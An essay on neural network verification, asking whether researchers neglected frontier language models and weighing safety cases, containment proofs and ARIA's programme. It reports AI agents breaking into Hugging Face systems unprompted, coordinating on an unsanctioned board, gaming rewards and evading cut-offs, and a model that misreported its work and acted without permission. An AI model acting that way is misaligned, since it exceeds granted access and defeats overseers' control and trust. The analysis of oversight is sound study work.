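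Probabilistic answers are often right. On the ACAS Xu networks, SobolBox reported 115 properties as proved, and no other tool contradicted it. On 21 questions about image generators, 19 of its answers counted as correct, and the other two were wrong or lacked a counterexample. Those two answers lost it 300 points in total, so its score on that benchmark was −110, which counted as zero.

The scoring can still reward guessing. Even with the 150-point penalty, a tool that guesses "proved" gains on average if it is right more than 94 per cent of the time. The organisers also accept a claimed proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so a lucky guess earns the same score as a real proof. Proofs that a second program can check would distinguish the two.

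### Whether these results count as verification

There is a good case for calling BEAVER verification. Its bounds follow from a theorem, and it uses branch and bound, as the leading neural network verifiers do. It is also right to focus on probability, because a useful guarantee about a sampled response has to limit how probable that response is.

BEAVER can be called verification, as long as the claim names the prompt. The objection is that a specification is supposed to cover a set of inputs, and BEAVER's set contains one prompt. Evaluating a function at a single input normally counts as running it. But BEAVER's bounds cover a set of outputs instead. They account for all of the prompt's possible responses, an astronomical number, including those BEAVER never examines.

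Wadhwa and colleagues also describe the result as a certificate "about the weights themselves". This is true in that anyone with the same weights can recompute it, but the method uses the weights only to run the model. They report that their software returned slightly different probabilities from run to run, so recomputing the certificate may not give identical results.

The word "verified" fits statistical bounds less well. They are mathematically respectable, and they may be what an engineer needs for a system whose use is stable and whose users aren't hostile. But they come from testing, with a careful account of the sampling error. A buyer who hears that a model is "verified" will reasonably assume that someone has ruled out failures even on untested inputs, which a statistical bound doesn't do. NNV avoids this confusion by keeping its probabilistic mode separate from its sound ones.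 SobolBox's documentation also makes the distinction clear, but the tool reports its result as "proved", which will mislead anyone who sees only that word.

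## The argument that the most capable systems were abandoned

Critics who say that verification researchers abandoned the most capable systems rely on five premises:

1. The most capable models carry the gravest risks.
2. No substitute for a proof about these models covers their behaviour.
3. A certificate of their internals would reduce the risks.
4. With more effort, researchers had a fair chance of producing one.
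5. No other field was better placed to try.

If all five are true, the field should have put much more work into language models after 2022. "Abandoned" is too strong, since nobody had certified a language model in the first place, but the argument works just as well with "neglected".

### Capability and access

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, without any human directing them to. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and a contractor for Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a several-day hack that the agents coordinated on a shared message board OpenAI had not sanctioned.

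A defender of the field can object that a system's danger depends heavily on what it is connected to, not just on its capability. A network of 13,000 parameters that steers an aircraft can kill people, while a far more capable model with no tools can only produce text. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* plays down the incident on similar grounds, noting that the agents were in a research setup with fewer protections than a public product would have.

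But the agents also gained access that nobody had given them. A collision-avoidance network can affect only what the aircraft's wiring connects it to, however good it is at its task. A system that can get around technical controls, as capable agents now can according to OpenAI's report, may expand its own access. This is a good reason to accept the first premise for agents, but it doesn't mean that every large model is more dangerous than every small controller.

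### What developers offered in 2026

A proof about generated code does not cover the model that wrote it, and a statistical bound applies only to prompts like the ones sampled. Developers of the largest models rely mainly on tests, reviews and monitoring.

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. OpenAI and Google DeepMind combine automated tests with red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a model's safeguards. Companies were still doing much of this testing themselves in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. That month Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves over a conversation. David Robinson, the lead writer of the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has since resigned.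 In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's view that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

Outside evaluators can examine only what the developer lets them. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of METR's investigation. OpenAI limited the scope to the week of the attack, although the wider episode had lasted two months, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The researchers used AI models to help analyse the evidence. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called this analysis "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it, which could not happen with a proof checker.

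OpenAI has also begun to borrow from older industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for what it does. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

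The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, let other models attack the sandboxes that contain it, keep records that agents cannot alter, and monitor runs live so that an alert can pause them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, goes further by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, with several layers of protection in case one fails.

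None of these measures is a proof about a model. A safety case could include a proof as evidence, but the guidelines call for review, red-teaming and monitoring instead. Developers had lowered their expectations of proof some time before. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that it is "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee" the real-world safety of an AI system, and that a safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

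Assurance without proof can still work. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of two problems it found in internal tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI could see that the model was less honest than the previous one without a definition of honesty that a computer could check.

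Critics can reply that tests find only the failures testers have thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to improve tests, but it depends on the first failures being survivable.

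The second premise is therefore true if "covers" means a guarantee that extends to untested situations. But a certificate covers only what is in its specification, so it would also leave gaps, which matter if they include the failures that worry people.

### A proof about the container or about the model

The July incident is a useful test of the third premise because the agents tried to escape and the containment failed to stop them. Engadget calls it essentially a failure of safeguards, but also reports OpenAI's account that the agents earned rewards in ways the developer hadn't intended, kept going at tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on each other's goals.

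A proof about the containment software would have a fairly clear specification. Let $C(M)$ be the container with a model $M$ running inside, and let $D$ be the list of permitted destinations. The developer wants to prove that

$$\text{for every } M, \text{ every message leaving } C(M) \text{ goes to an address in } D.$$

OpenAI now thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access, so during training $D$ would contain nothing outside the company. A second rule would forbid messages between agents meant to be isolated from each other. Neither rule requires anyone to define harm or deception, and like the gate on an agent's tools, both would hold for any model. OpenAI currently tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. A failed attempt is evidence about those models, but next year's models may be better at escaping.

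As a precedent for such proofs, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites a programme by the American defence research agency DARPA in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the proofs for seL4 run to about 19 lines for every line of code, and at that rate a million lines of containment software would need 19 million lines of proof. A verified kernel also gives little protection if an agent can escape through another service it is allowed to reach. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should attack every service a model could touch during training.

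No software proof would have covered the people in charge either. Engadget reports that staff first noticed the unauthorised activity in May and cut off access, but that the agents kept finding other ways out during May and June. When their activity contributed to an outage in early July, the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or why it mattered.

A proof about the model would have needed a specification too. "The agent stays within its authorised scope" is what people want, but scope depends on what the user meant. A narrower version might say that an agent attempts to reach a forbidden address with probability at most $q$, whatever text it has read. That text includes messages from other agents, so the proof would have to cover almost anything a capable model might write. The limit would also have to be very small. According to Engadget, some agents objected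 to certain tasks on ethical grounds, and others carried on in their place. If each of 1,000 agents independently makes the attempt with probability 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Bringing this down to 0.1 per cent requires a $q$ of about one in a million. Real agents are not independent when they adopt goals from each other, so even that might not be enough.

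For the July incident, the proof about the container would have been more useful, and researchers were much closer to being able to write it. But containment matters most during training. OpenAI says that as a model gains broader access, the company relies more on alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend, and on controls around the model. An assistant that can read email and use a browser has to work outside the container to do its job. GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of exceeding its authority would worry a customer even if OpenAI's sandboxes were perfect, and only a guarantee about the model would apply in every setting where it is used.

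Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Max Tegmark, would put the proofs in the infrastructure. Andrew Dickson had argued that physics and biology lack complete symbolic rules. Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He wrote that physicists do have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models of its own subject. His more important point was that nobody has to verify an arbitrary system, because engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove. He relayed forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which would make such work take little effort.

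Someone asked him whether he meant that one could prove a system like the human brain would always act safely. He answered that his aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks by building software and hardware that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break. An untrusted AI could still contribute designs if it supplied proofs that trusted machines could check.

This is a good answer to Dickson about software but a weaker one about biology. One reader pointed out that nobody has predicted how water freezes from the fundamental laws without using measurements of freezing water. Complete laws are of limited use in a proof if no one can calculate their consequences for a human cell.

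Another reader raised a problem closer to the Hugging Face case. Proving that a program resists attack is feasible, but proving that it won't damage someone else's system is much harder. To show that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server, the proof would need a description of that server, including its bugs. Omohundro's approach avoids this by having the server's owner prove that it is secure. In July, that would have required proofs for Hugging Face's systems and for any others the agents might have tried instead. Omohundro expects the most dangerous period to be the transition, while old unverified systems remain in use.

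The third premise is true of an ideal certificate that covers everything an agent might read and everything it should not do. It is doubtful for the certificates researchers know how to specify, because a guard or a verified container could often enforce the same rule. The critics' argument is stronger for deployed agents than for the incident that makes it urgent.

### A verifier written in two months

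Whether more effort would have helped depends partly on what kind of effort was missing. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, is the best evidence that programming now takes little human labour. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a description that Ladner and colleagues reprint, they call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a person says what the program should do and an AI model writes most of the code. The tool combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and several other known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards, which they describe as "maybe new".

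Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older verifier that they maintain with a colleague, and it came eleventh. This comparison overstates the coding agent's advantage, because nnenum took part in only 12 of the 30 benchmarks and ran without a graphics card, while vibecheck attempted all 30. Still, two people and a coding agent beat tools that other groups had been improving for years.

Another entry suggests that building a respectable verifier takes less work than one might expect, even without an agent. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen kept minimal to serve as a baseline, finished ninth of thirteen. It searches for a counterexample, tries two standard ways of computing bounds from the library behind α,β-CROWN, and gives up if neither settles the question.

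With coding agents, a researcher who wants to try fifty ways of bounding softmax no longer has to implement each one by hand. This matters because some of the recent gains on attention came from an idea that researchers had left in an appendix since 2020. With more help testing ideas, they might have picked it up sooner.

But a coding agent doesn't shrink a language model or stop its bounds from loosening with depth. None of the competition's benchmarks includes a complete language model, so vibecheck's success there is no evidence that it would scale to one. The competition also suits an agent because every change to the program can be scored. No equivalent benchmark exists for certifying chatbots, partly because people haven't agreed on what such a certificate should establish. A verifier that an agent wrote in two months may also be hard to trust, since its code is new and unverified.

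Vibecheck is therefore a better argument for trying now than for blaming anyone who didn't try in 2023. Each new method for transformers then took months of a skilled researcher's time, which could have gone into controllers or image classifiers, where a result was much more likely. By 2026, developing a new method took much less time.

The argument also depends on how much the field would have given up by moving to language models. In *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?* (2025), Taylor Johnson, whose group at Vanderbilt develops NNV, credits the field with better scalability and with case studies in areas from autonomy to medicine, then asks whether this progress has been useful so far. If it hasn't been very useful, the field would have given up little by working on language models, and even a one-in-ten chance of success might have justified a serious attempt. It would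 have given up more if verified controllers turn out to prevent accidents. Johnson's question doesn't settle this, but it means defenders of the field's choice can't simply assume that its other work was more valuable.

### Why ARIA changed course

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme might look like an abandoned attempt to secure advanced AI with mathematics. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, began the programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework. He wanted to show that frontier AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a formal specification.

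In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for this workflow, and moved its £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought commercial developers would soon produce most of the abilities he needed anyway, and he had come to think that probably no applicant would be selected. When a colleague suggested stopping at once, he quickly agreed.

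The second reason was political. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its revised thesis of May 2026 that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure that now depend on the internet.

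Neither reason concerns the difficulty of certifying a language model's weights, which was not the cancelled team's purpose. The revised thesis still includes neural networks, but as controllers, for example in a power grid. Its long appendix of possible applications ranges from compilers to clinical trials but doesn't include proving anything about a language model.

So the programme supports the critics in one way. A funder with a strong interest in both mathematics and AI safety decided that its money was best spent on protecting the world from capable models and putting them to work, not on certifying the models themselves. Ammann also admits that how much the programme can get out of AI agents "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and she lists as an open question whether one should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A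 proof checker will catch an untrustworthy agent's false proofs, but it won't make the agent look for true ones.

The episode also shows the risk of starting work that may soon become much easier. ARIA had planned to fund abilities that arrived sooner without its help, and by the time it could have chosen a team, little was left for the team to do. Similarly, a verification group that spent 2023 to 2025 hand-coding transformer bounds might have found in 2026 that an agent could redo the work in weeks, leaving the group's ideas still useful but perhaps not much of its engineering.

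### Who else could have tried

The best case for the fifth premise is that verification researchers know how to produce sound bounds, and few others in AI have had reason to insist on soundness. But certifying a frontier model would also require its weights, a great deal of computing power and some understanding of what the weights do. Developers have the weights and the computing power, and some employ interpretability researchers. Academic groups can work on open-weight models, but they can't certify closed models because they don't have the weights.

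Even after a serious incident, METR got only a few days in OpenAI's offices, which suggests how far outsiders are from that kind of access. Cryptography might eventually help. Ammann's thesis mentions ways to produce proof certificates that third parties can check without seeing sensitive information. A developer could then prove something about a secret model and publish the certificate. Someone would still have to find the proof, probably the developer.

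The fifth premise is therefore false as stated. Developers were better placed in most respects, and the right team would probably have included both developers and university researchers. University groups still share the blame, because they could have proposed small language models as a benchmark without any company's help.

### Tegmark's proposal to require bounds by law

Developers could have tried, but they had no legal reason to. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence "without provable safety bounds, without quantitative safety bounds at least, should be illegal". He compares this to the ban on selling a medicine when nobody can say what percentage of patients will suffer side effects.

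The requirement in the second half of that sentence is much weaker than the one in the first. Drug companies get their percentages from trials on samples of people, so the analogy supports requiring statistical bounds. Developers could supply such bounds today for many ordinary failures without proving anything about the weights.

The comparison with drug trials works less well for the dangers Tegmark has in mind. Models, unlike medicines, may recognise that they are being tested. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether this happens and set thresholds for blocking a run. A catastrophe might also harm everyone, rather than a single patient. If each of 100 training runs carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 9.5 per cent. Nobody can estimate such a risk by letting catastrophes happen and counting them,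 so the estimate has to come from expert judgement or from knowledge of how the model works. A certificate of internals would offer some of that knowledge, which testing can't provide.

A law requiring provable bounds would, for now, ban every frontier model, because no developer could comply. Tegmark might welcome that, and the law would give companies a reason to fund verification. But it would have to specify the property to be proved, and a badly chosen property would let developers comply by proving something trivial.

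OpenAI's own request is very different. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September 2026, Lehane called for national rules that are mandatory and "capability-based", which presumably means that a developer's duties would depend on what its model can do. That would bring more models under regulation, but it sets no limit on how often they may fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly ties the company's practices to Californian and European law and to risk management standards such as ISO 42001, which concerns how an organisation is run. An organisation can follow good procedures and still not know how likely its model is to do something terrible.

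### Giving up a method and giving up the aim

The word "abandoned" conflates giving up on proving things from a model's weights with giving up on making the most capable systems safe. A researcher may do the first because she thinks the method won't work, and still try to make those systems safe in other ways.

The groups discussed so far gave up different things. The Alignment Research Center gave up on proof but still studies weights to learn about rare dangers in advanced models. The team behind BEAVER kept rigorous bounds and still worked on a language model, but gave up reasoning about sets of prompts. ARIA kept proof but gave up on a timely international agreement about gatekeepers. None of them stopped caring about capable systems, and one can dispute their methods without accusing them of that.

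The accusation applies more strongly to groups that kept the method but never took up the aim. A team that certifies cruise controls has a good aim of its own. But if it justifies its funding by pointing to the dangers of advanced AI, critics can fairly ask how a proof about a network with a few thousand parameters reduces those dangers. There may be an answer, perhaps that the same methods will eventually scale, but then the team should be able to say what would have to improve and how it would know.

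### When "verified AI" means a verified component

Descriptions of results can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a company puts a verified firewall around an uncertified agent and sells the combination as "verified AI". Even if every theorem involved is true, a customer could conclude that somebody had proved the agent trustworthy, when the proof covers only the traffic that passes through the firewall. The customer might then give the agent access to payroll, where the firewall doesn't apply.

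ARIA's choice of name, "Safeguarded AI", is better than most because it refers to safeguards around the AI and implies nothing about the AI itself. The revised thesis is less precise. It describes a future in which AI-produced artefacts carry quantitative guarantees, and says that there "AI can be trusted to operate" in areas that now need constant human oversight. But the guarantees Ammann describes apply to the artefacts. An agent that produces a power-grid controller proven correct may not be safe to operate the grid without supervision.

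Elsewhere she identifies the same problem from the buyer's side. Someone who didn't carry out a verification needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system they have. For a firewall, the buyer can check that the installed program matches the one in the theorem. With "verified AI" there may be nothing to match, because the buyer can't tell from the phrase which part was verified, against what specification or under which assumptions. A seller who instead claims that "the firewall passes only listed traffic, whatever the agent does, provided the hardware works as modelled" gives the buyer something to check and makes it obvious that the payroll system needs separate protection.
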